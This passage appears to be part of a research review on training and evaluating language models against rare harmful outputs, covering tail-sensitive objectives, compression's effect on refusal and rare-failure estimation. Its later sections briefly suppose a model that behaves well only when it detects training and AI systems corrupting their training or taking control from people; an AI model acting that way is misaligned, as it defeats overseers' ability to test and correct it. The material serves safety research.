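The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters. The table compares the adjustable model with separate models, each trained at one value of α with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The safety score is the negative of a harm score from a cost model, and sentiment is the probability a classifier assigns to a review being positive.

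| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Fixed at worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst 90% is close to ordinary training. On the safety task, training on only the worst 10% raised the mean of the worst fifth by 2.9 points and the broader mean slightly. For film reviews, there seems to be a trade-off between the two means, but it may not be real, because the scores varied by about 0.25 between runs.

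With unlimited capacity and perfect training, the adjustable model's ideal solution would be the same for every α, as shown above. The large differences between the fixed models must come from limited capacity, imperfect training or details of the method, such as how it ranks outputs. These differences are encouraging for developers who train small models, but the same gap might not appear in a large one. However, Liu and colleagues report that their adjustable model also worked with 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters.

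A different language model, Gemma 4, also judged the outputs. On the safety task, it rated the separately trained models above the adjustable one in 53 to 56% of comparisons, so the adjustable model was nearly as good. Telling an untrained model how cautious to be worked much worse.

An adjustable setting also carries a risk of its own. A developer who lets users choose α lets them turn the protection down.

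### Outputs that training almost never samples

The most common algorithms learn only from outputs that the model produces. On average, an output's direct effect on training is proportional to its probability multiplied by how far its reward is from a baseline, such as the average reward, so training has less direct effect on a harmful output as that output becomes rarer.

Consider a model with only two possible outputs, one good and one harmful, and a single parameter that sets the odds between them. Let p be the probability of the harmful output and d the difference in reward. When p is small, gradient ascent on the expected reward changes it at the rate

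dp/dt ≈ −d p²

so after a long time t, p is about 1/(dt). Getting down to one in 10,000 takes about ten times as long as getting down to one in 1,000, and each further factor of ten takes ten times as long again.

Random sampling makes this worse. If a harmful output has a probability of one in a million, a training run that samples 100,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of never producing it. CVaR can raise the weight only of outputs that are sampled. The harmful output's probability can still fall indirectly if the model learns to avoid similar outputs or makes other outputs more likely.

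Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose to train a second model that produces bad outputs on purpose. Their method, RePULSe, repeats four steps:

1. The main model writes outputs, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates it to raise their expected reward.
2. The second model writes outputs to the same prompts. Its training target is a distribution proportional to p × exp(−k × reward), where p is the main model's probability for the output and k is a constant.
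3. The software reweights the second model's outputs to bring them closer to this target, since the second model is imperfect.
4. A further update lowers the main model's probability of producing those outputs.

The factor p focuses training on bad outputs that the main model might produce. The exponential factor makes them common enough to sample. For example, if k = 2, an output with a probability of one in a million and a reward 10 below the others makes up 99.8% of the target distribution. In the two-output model, training that samples the harmful output at every step lowers its log-probability at a constant rate, so each tenfold reduction in its probability takes the same time.

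Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a problem small enough that they could calculate the answer exactly. DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and the researchers added up the probability of every completion that contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Two ordinary algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, quickly lowered this probability and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended with a far lower probability than either, with almost the same average reward.

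The RePULSe experiments then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe samples outputs from two models, which takes about twice as much computation per update. Every method was given the same number of sampled outputs, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward (minus the KL penalty) and the frequency of very low rewards, although for the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe also outperformed a method that reweighted the main model's own outputs toward the same target, which supports the idea that finding bad outputs matters, in addition to giving them more weight.

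The models also seemed more resistant to an automated attack that adds ten tokens to a prompt, but the researchers tried this on only ten prompts.

These tests provide little evidence about extremely rare outputs. The researchers sampled 10,000 replies from each trained 1-billion-parameter model, far too few to detect a failure rate of one in a million. Only the two-token experiment measured small probabilities directly.

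Halving the updates also hurts performance when the main model still has a lot to learn. With weaker KL penalties, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates. It therefore looks better suited to the end of training than to the beginning. Another difficulty is that a well-trained starting model gives the second model few bad outputs to learn from. For a highly capable chatbot, the second model would also be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it.

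### Protecting the worst-served group

Preference training can also neglect people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO to methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. These methods raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular one in that country, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. Over five runs, the group method gave the worst-performing country a lower loss and higher accuracy than the same method did with an average loss.

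The extra weight went mainly to two countries, apparently Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, and Egypt had nearly twice as much as China. Weighting each country by the inverse of its amount of data would have given Japan's examples the least weight. In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues found that weighting by inverse size recovers much of the benefit if groups differ only in size. This weighting has no effect if the groups are equally large but differ in difficulty.

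The researchers also propose a compromise between the average and the worst case:

(1 − χ) × (average group loss) + χ × (worst group loss)

With five groups and χ = 0.5, each group always has between 10% and 60% of the weight. This limits the damage if noise makes one group look worse than it is. How to choose χ is still an open question. The paper suggests that groups could also be types of task, such as helpful and harmful requests, but doesn't test this.

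### Groups defined by difficulty

Developers often don't know which groups to protect. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues created groups from the model's own performance. They trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Their software estimated each problem's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, and used it to sort the problems into ten bins. It gave more weight to bins with higher losses.

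The table shows average pass@8 on the test benchmarks.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% |

The gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. All figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

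In the later part of training, most of the weight was on bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 0.6 and 0.9. If every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, the model gets 11 to 25% of single answers right in this range. These problems are difficult, but the model can already solve them some of the time, and Panaganti and colleagues call them the "learnable frontier". The hardest problems are in bin 0, which the methods define as a pass@8 below 0.1. Two captions conflict with this definition: one describes bin 0 as solved problems, and the other refers to the top bins as the hardest.

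The training rule helps explain this. For each problem, the model writes four answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the mean of the four. If all four are wrong, every difference is zero, and multiplying it by a larger weight has no effect. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all four answers are wrong in 96% of cases. The loss that sets the weights is also based mainly on these differences, which average to zero for every problem before an update, so it doesn't single out problems that the model always fails.

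This version of group DRO therefore differs from one that protects the group with the lowest accuracy. It still raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6% in a small test on the MATH benchmark, while a more standard version reached 37.7%. The main results are averages over benchmarks, so they don't show how performance changed on the hardest problems.

The researchers also kept the weights equal and varied how many answers the model wrote for each problem, with an average of four. The relative gains in pass@8 were 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. Sampling more answers where the outcome was uncertain worked about as well as changing the weights, much as it did for rare harmful outputs.

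If a chatbot encouraged every manic user's delusions, giving those conversations extra weight in this kind of training would achieve nothing, because all its replies would be equally bad. It would first need examples of good replies. A reward model that gives partial credit would also help, because it could score some bad replies higher than others.

The distillation experiments of Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the worst-case term contributes. Even plain group DRO, despite its instability, beat a fixed mixture of domains on all six benchmarks. Removing the extra weight on declining domains from their improved version lowered five of the six scores by no more than 2% and raised the other by 1.3%. Removing the correction for noise lowered all six, by up to 4.7%. These are single runs, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from adjusting the mixture reliably, and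 less from protecting the worst domain.

### Small models and stand-ins for harm

The CVaR and RePULSe experiments are closer to the safety problem than the image benchmarks because they measure bad outputs from language models. But most of them used models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and outputs of no more than 100 tokens. A larger model might produce fewer bad outputs under ordinary training, leaving a tail-sensitive objective less to improve. Those outputs would also be harder to find by sampling, so a method that seeks them out could become more valuable if it still works at that scale.

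A low reward is also an imperfect sign of harm. Zhao and colleagues noticed that nonsense and irrelevant replies often scored badly, so they counted only outputs below a very low threshold as undesirable, and accepted that they would miss some harmful ones. Without such a threshold, CVaR trains on the nonsense as well. If the reward model gives a dangerous but confident reply a high score, CVaR leaves that reply out of the tail. Because CVaR concentrates training on the outputs that the reward model scores lowest, the reward model's errors have more influence than in an average over all outputs.

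The studies of harmful outputs do little to check whether the models remained useful. Perplexity and word variety would not show that a chatbot had stopped answering ordinary medical questions. Liu and colleagues' safety task scores only harmlessness, so a model could do well on it by refusing every request. A fair test of the chatbot would count dangerous replies to users in distress, needless refusals, and alarmed replies to people who are merely excited. It would also compare training objectives at the same level of general ability.

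## What pruned and quantized models lose

After training a model, developers often compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes whole layers or some of the weights, which are the parameters that scale the signals inside the network. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. With 4 bits, for example, a weight can take only sixteen values, so the software rounds it to one of them.

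Researchers can test a model before and after compression to see which abilities it lost. This provides evidence about limited capacity that small networks trained from scratch can't, because they never learned some of the rare material in their data.

### Atypical images and rare diseases

Average accuracy can hide uneven damage, as Hooker, Courville and colleagues showed in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and gradually removed the smallest weights during training. They trained 30 networks for each setting to separate the effects of compression from random variation between runs. They tested whether each class's accuracy changed by a different amount from the overall accuracy. They also counted the images on which the compressed networks' most common prediction differed from the uncompressed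 networks' most common prediction.

| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

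Some of these changes are due to chance. At the study's significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would show a significant change even if compression affected all of them equally. The count is barely above that for 16-bit weights but far above it for heavy pruning, where the classes that did worse lost much more on average than the others gained. The damage from quantization was less uneven than the damage from heavy pruning.

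Volunteers then compared images whose prediction had changed with images whose prediction had not. Among those with changed predictions, 44% required a fine distinction, such as rock crab from fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, also compared with 9%. The uncompressed networks correctly classified only 40% of the images that 90% pruning affected, compared with 81% of the rest. Pruning therefore affected the difficult cases, which included both unusual images worth recognizing and errors in the data. When tail-sensitive objectives select examples by their loss, they pick out the same mixture.

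ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so the rarity of a class can't explain much of this. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied rarity directly in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, using skin images and chest X-rays. In the X-ray data, the most common label, "no finding", had 44,625 training images and the rarest condition had 88. They tested four pruning methods, removing up to 95% of the weights. With every method, performance on rarer conditions generally began to fall at lower levels of pruning and fell further in the end, although some classes broke the pattern.

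This agrees with the 2019 results and extends them to rare classes. It also helps with a weakness of the earlier study, which kept training the networks while pruning them. Khalid and colleagues used magnitude pruning and random pruning on fully trained networks, with no further training. They also used two gradient-based methods, SNIP and GraSP, to prune networks before training the remaining weights on the medical images. Performance on rare conditions suffered in both cases, so the pattern doesn't depend on whether training follows pruning.

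However, the measure Khalid and colleagues report, the relative fall in average precision, exaggerates the effect. Average precision scores how well a network ranks images with a condition above images without it. Random ranking scores about 0.38 on "no finding" and 0.003 on the rarest condition in the test set, because those are the labels' shares of the images. If a network starts at 0.7 on the common label and 0.2 on the rare one, and pruning reduces it to guessing, it loses 46% of the first score and 99% of the second. The relative losses would therefore show some correlation with label frequency even if pruning destroyed the same share of what the network had learned about each class.

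### Refusal in small models with missing layers

Pruning can also make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers that least changed the signal passing through them. The models refused 66 to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning and 29 to 51% afterwards.

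Other abilities declined much more. The models kept at most 7% of their original score in school mathematics and at most 5% in function calling, the ability to produce correctly formatted commands for other software. The safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, so a model that refuses everything scores 50%. After correction for that baseline, the models kept 29 to 64% of their safety score.

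Rarity probably doesn't fully explain this, since developers train models like these on a lot of mathematics. A more likely reason is that a solution or a command requires many correct steps in a row, and one mistake can spoil it. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if a standard refusal phrase appeared near its beginning. They did not check whether the other replies to unsafe prompts were harmful, and some may have been useless.

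### What recovery training restores

Developers usually train a model briefly after pruning it, a step Dhoka and colleagues call healing. The unpruned model first generates answers to prompts from six pools: structured output, function calling, instructions, mathematics, safety and general questions. The safety pool mixes harmful and harmless requests. The pruned model then trains on the unpruned model's answers, for a million tokens in most runs.

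The researchers compared three ways to divide the tokens among the pools. The first gave every pool an equal share, and the second gave more to the abilities that pruning had damaged most. The third used a planner, which ran 21 short trials and chose the mixture with the highest predicted total score. For the Qwen model, the planner gave no tokens to safety. The table shows the results, with "about" marking rates calculated from the published scores.

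| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 97% | 51% | 46 |
| Healed, equal shares | about 99% | 59% | about 40 |
| Healed, shares in proportion to damage | about 68% | 9% | about 59 |
| Healed, no safety tokens | 50% | 6% | 44 |

Without safety data, the model had no examples of how often to refuse. The planner's score did not reveal this problem because very different refusal rates produce almost the same safety score: refusing 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones gives 0.73, and refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones gives 0.72. By that measure, the model had almost completely recovered, so safety tokens could add little to the total.

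The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests fell from 46 points to about 17 after pruning, then returned to 44 after ordinary training with no safety data. That training had apparently restored most of the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, but left it much less likely to refuse either. This fits the idea that a rare behaviour shares many features with common tasks. It also means that the drop from 97% to 50% in refusals of harmful requests greatly overstates the loss of knowledge, although a model that answers half of all unsafe requests may still be unacceptable.

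A small number of safety examples may be enough to raise refusal again. The proportional rule gave safety examples only about 5% of the tokens, if damage on the planning questions resembled damage on the test questions. The resulting model separated harmful from harmless requests better than the original.

Dhoka and colleagues also tried a planner that maximized the lowest predicted score. On three of the four models, it did worse than equal shares on average across abilities. The lowest score after healing was nearly always in mathematics, so this kind of objective would tend to favour mathematics over refusal. It protects a safety behaviour only while that behaviour has the lowest score, which depends partly on the scale the developer chooses.

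### Quality scores and refusal after quantization

Developers may check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety only if quality has dropped. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined this shortcut across 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The quality scores measured how coherent a model's output was and how closely it matched reference answers.

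In nine combinations, quality fell by less than two points or rose, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The 68-point fall was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose quality score rose by 8 points. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 replies, which did not change the classification of any of these cases. No quality measure was consistently related to any safety measure. They rose and fell together within some models and moved in opposite directions within others.

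The number of bits doesn't explain the losses. Seven of the nine cases came from eleven models stored in two 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ. In Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit format, refusal changed by less than three points according to the main judge. The study did not separately measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the models whose refusals fell may also have become less overcautious.

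*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain why the effects vary so much. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 harmful prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. But its refusal rate on harmless requests written in a similar style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it was not simply safer. In a different test, a 4-bit Qwen model produced harmful content more often than the original. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

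Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual versions moved refusal up or down, but the average effect was close to zero. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, not from a general loss of precision. If 4-bit weights had lacked the capacity to store refusal, random errors of that size should have done similar harm. The result also fits the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a model's stored information could in principle fit into 4-bit weights, although ordinary rounding may not preserve it.

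Average loss was a poor warning sign here too. With half the usual rounding error, the Llama model predicted harmless replies almost as well as before, but its rate of compliance with harmful prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. A few changed replies are weak evidence of such a shift, because in one test even 8-bit versions changed the judged outcome on 3 to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. Developers therefore need to compare rates on the same large set of prompts before and after compression.

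### Changes inside compressed models

Refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in the internal activations, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that such a direction still controlled refusal in compressed versions of two Llama models. Its cosine similarity to the original model's direction was at least 0.99 after quantization (1 means identical), but ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning. They conclude that this difference explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

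Later evidence weakens that conclusion. Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in every quantized model whose direction he measured, including models that had lost much of their refusal. Chhabra and Khalili's own results also raise a doubt. One of their pruning methods uses sample text to decide which weights matter. Models pruned using safety-related text resisted harmful requests better than those pruned using general instructions, even though their refusal direction had moved further from the original. How far the direction moves is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model loses.

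The effect of the sample text is more useful to a developer. A pruning method that keeps the weights most active on a sample of ordinary text can discard weights that matter mainly for unusual requests. Adding safety examples to the sample is similar to changing the data mixture in training and doesn't require a tail-sensitive objective.

Pruned models can also fail by producing nonsense. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a 13-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. A separate AI judge sorted the model's replies to harmful requests into three categories.

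| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Half the weights removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit weights | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

The pruned model's coherent refusals fell by almost half, and more than a fifth of its replies made no sense, yet it would look like the safest of the three if judged by harmful compliance alone. Quantization reduced refusals less and produced few incoherent replies. An incoherent reply from a chatbot also fails a user in distress, so an evaluation should count such replies separately from both good and harmful ones.

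### How far compression supports the capacity explanation

A pruned model differs from a small model trained on the same data. The collapse in mathematical performance after pruning suggests that removing weights by size or by layer can destroy a feature that is very useful for a common task, which training on the average loss would not do. Recovery training is more like learning with limited capacity, because the remaining weights can adapt to the data. The most direct test would compare a pruned model with a model of the same size trained from scratch and check whether both fail on the same rare behaviours.

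Removing weights can also make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes about 3% of a model's weights to reduce harmful output. The rate of unsafe replies fell from 24.2% to 4.33% in one Mistral model and from 15.8% to 3.83% in another. This suggests that refusal is not always the first ability a model loses when its capacity shrinks, and that which weights a method removes can matter more than how many.

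Refusal may also be fragile for reasons other than rarity. Developers usually teach it late in training, and much of it depends on the first few words of a reply, so a small disturbance that changes those words can change the rest. To test whether rarity is the cause, researchers could teach a model two harmless habits, a rare one and a common one, and then compress it. They would teach the rare habit, such as opening every reply about birds with a fixed phrase, at the same stage and with the same number of examples as refusal, and the common habit with many more examples. If refusal and the rare habit both declined more than the common one, rarity would be the better explanation. If only refusal declined, the cause would be something other than rarity.

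None of these studies compares compressed versions of otherwise identical models trained under average-case and tail-sensitive objectives, so it also remains unclear whether a different training objective would have helped. Even if a model learned a rare behaviour under a tail-sensitive objective, compression might still damage that behaviour. A developer who has to compress a chatbot can take more direct precautions by testing the compressed version and including safety examples in its recovery training.

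## Estimates of failures too rare to appear in training or testing

If a training sample contains no instance of a failure, the objective has no term for it, and changing the tilt or α cannot add one. The model may still handle the missing case because it has learned from similar ones, but training does not test whether it does. If a situation arises once in a million cases, a random training set of a million examples has a 37% chance of not including it.

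Testing has the same limit. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million queries a day, and its developer first tests it on 10,000 queries drawn from the same traffic.

| True failure rate | Chance that the test sees a failure | Failures per day in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1 |

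If the failure rate is one in a million, the test will almost certainly find no failures, and the deployed chatbot will fail about every 14 minutes. After n independent test cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. So 10,000 cases without a failure are compatible with a rate as high as about 0.03%, or 30,000 failures a day. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million cases without a failure.

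### When a good average is enough

Whether a hundred failures a day are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, all that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can train on unusual cases as they arise, so they don't have to anticipate them. A chatbot that is curt with one user in a million fits this description, and its hundred daily failures can become training examples if somebody notices them.

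Christiano makes the claim precise. Let ρ be the most utility a single decision can lose, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of a well-aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. With k = 100 and the constant set to 1, the average shortfall per decision is at most 0.1ρ after a million decisions and 0.01ρ after a hundred million. Gradient descent on the average loss achieves such a bound if the losses are convex. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar bound for them.

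The average in this argument is of utility, so it weights errors by their harm, as severity-weighted ERM does. The argument also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people. Even if they can't, Christiano warns that things could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understands.

The chatbot's replies to users in distress are harder to classify as high-stakes or low-stakes. A developer can't take back a reply that encouraged someone's delusions, so the stakes are high for that person. But the formal definition compares the damage done before retraining with everything at stake, and by that standard a company could call the same reply low-stakes. How much one such reply should count is a moral question that the choice of training objective can't settle.

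### Training against an adversary

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano considers failures that are unacceptable even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The post describes a system by two numbers, its probability of ever causing a catastrophe and the reward it earns if it doesn't. Averaging the two would let a high reward make up for a higher probability of catastrophe.

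The proposed way around the sampling limit is a judge, which Christiano calls an oracle, that can say whether any sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic. The judge can assess imagined sequences as well as real ones, so training can cover events that have never happened. With unlimited access to the judge, the method is simple:

1. Run the system in every possible environment.
2. If any run ends in catastrophe, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again.
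3. When no run does, let the system act in the real world.

This process ends for a competent learner, but the search in the first step is too large to carry out. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens.

Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a second model, the adversary, which stands in for the environment and receives a reward whenever it provokes a catastrophe. Each catastrophe becomes training data for the main system. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the developers hope that real-world conditions won't provoke a catastrophe either.

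This adds cases to the training data that random sampling would have missed, so an average can include them and a tail-sensitive objective can give them extra weight. The second model that Zhao and colleagues trained to write bad replies similarly supplies rare outputs for training.

The hope in the last step is the weak point. Wu and Hilton note that protection against one method of searching for failures generally transfers poorly to others, so a system can withstand the adversary used in training and still fail against a different method. A model might also misbehave only when it detects no signs of training. The adversary would then have to imitate deployment closely enough that the model detects none.

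The judge can also fail, because a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human reviewer. Christiano therefore thinks the judge should be a team of people and AI systems more capable than the system in training. The judge has to assess the system's decision as well as the outcome, because an environment that can do anything could produce a disaster whatever the system did. Christiano doesn't expect adversarial training to be enough by itself, though it may combine well with other techniques.

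### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

Wu and Hilton set a more modest goal of estimating how probable a failure is, which they call low-probability estimation. Given a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the model's output, the task is to estimate the probability that a random input produces an output with that property, when the probability is too small to measure by sampling.

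The tests used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, or English words in random order. A model "failed" when its top choice for the next token was one particular token, which is harmless. For each model and distribution, the researchers ran the model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each token was the top choice, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

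**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the failure is common, and weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million under the original distribution and one in ten under the new one. Failures are then 100,000 times as common, so each counts as 0.00001 of a failure. A thousand samples would contain about a hundred failures, which add up to 0.001, and dividing by a thousand gives an estimate of one in a million.

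Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. One method uses gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's score, then makes the tokens that raise it more frequent, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high score. This second method can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

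**Activation extrapolation** estimates the probability of a failure without needing to find an input that causes it. The main version records the activations just before the model's output for n random inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, giving n² artificial records (4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs), and counts how many would produce the target token.

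A failure might require two independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a thousand. Among 65,536 inputs, each condition would hold about 66 times, but the two would probably never occur together. Multiplying their rates still gives the correct failure rate, one in a million. If the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low.

Both kinds of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, which beat plain sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, the position-by-position one did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. A cruder form of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same value every time.

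The researchers scored each estimate only by its ratio to the true probability, with a larger penalty for underestimates, which suits a safety test. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The researchers also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer facing an unknown failure would have no such probabilities to fit the formula to, so the methods would probably do worse in practice.

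The setting is also far from a chatbot, where the tokens in a message depend on each other and a harmful reply is usually longer than one token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both points and suggest using another model to generate realistic inputs and a third to judge the outputs.

### Minimizing the estimate

If the estimate is a smooth function of the model's parameters, a developer can lower it with gradient descent. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalizes adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause the failure and trains the model on them. Lowering an estimate made with importance sampling works the same way. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, so a developer could in principle use it to reduce a failure that nobody has managed to trigger.

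Another of their examples shows that finding a failure and estimating its probability are different problems. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but the codes behave as if they were random, so it is easy to estimate the probability of any one of them as about one in 2²⁵⁶.

An estimated failure probability is an average over a whole distribution of inputs rather than a sample. Minimizing it would therefore be average-case training, but on a quantity that a finite sample can't show. A developer could also multiply the probability by the harm the failure would cause. To allow for distribution shift, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment, including inputs that would expose a model that behaves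 well only in training.

They propose this kind of training but don't try it. One danger is that training would lower the estimate without lowering the true failure rate. Activation extrapolation assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, and training could lower the estimate by making them depend on each other. A developer would need a separate estimate, not used in training, to notice this.

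### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Methods from 2026 estimate how often complete replies fail. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies per harmful request. They also used importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling.

Another approach uses a less safety-trained version of the same model, which developers usually have and which fails often. At each step, software mixes the two versions' scores for every possible next token and draws a token from the mixture. Harmful replies are common and easy to count when the mixture is mostly the unsafe version, and they become rarer as the safe version's share rises. In tests with Qwen3-4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed, the logarithm of the harmful-reply rate fell roughly in a straight line as that share rose, once the rate was below 50%. Extending the line to the pure safe version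 gives an estimate of its failure rate.

The test used harmful requests that the safe version had refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The mixing method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies.

The line may not stay straight, and the two versions might fail in different ways. Suppose the unsafe version of the chatbot praises a manic user's business plans, while the safe version's rare failure is to tell the user to stop taking medication. Mixing in more of the unsafe version would produce more praise, but it wouldn't show how often the safe version gives the advice about medication.

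### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer may care less about any one prompt than about the worst of the millions that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller evaluation to predict how likely that worst prompt is to produce a harmful reply. They replace the yes-or-no result of each test with an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful reply. A query that produced a safe reply may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful one, so these probabilities give information about failures that did not occur in testing.

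The method uses only the ten evaluation queries with the highest elicitation probabilities p, and converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

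For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the line implies the same factor each time the fraction of queries falls tenfold. The top 0.01% should then reach 10⁻⁴·⁵, or one in 32,000, and the top 0.001% about one in 2,400. Testers could therefore see no harmful reply to a thousand queries and still predict that among 100,000 queries, one will probably be thousands of times more likely to elicit a harmful reply than a typical test query.

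The same forecast gives the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to cause a failure, because small risks add up over many queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each generated by another model. To save computation, the main tests measured a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

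| Forecast of the worst query | Straight line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
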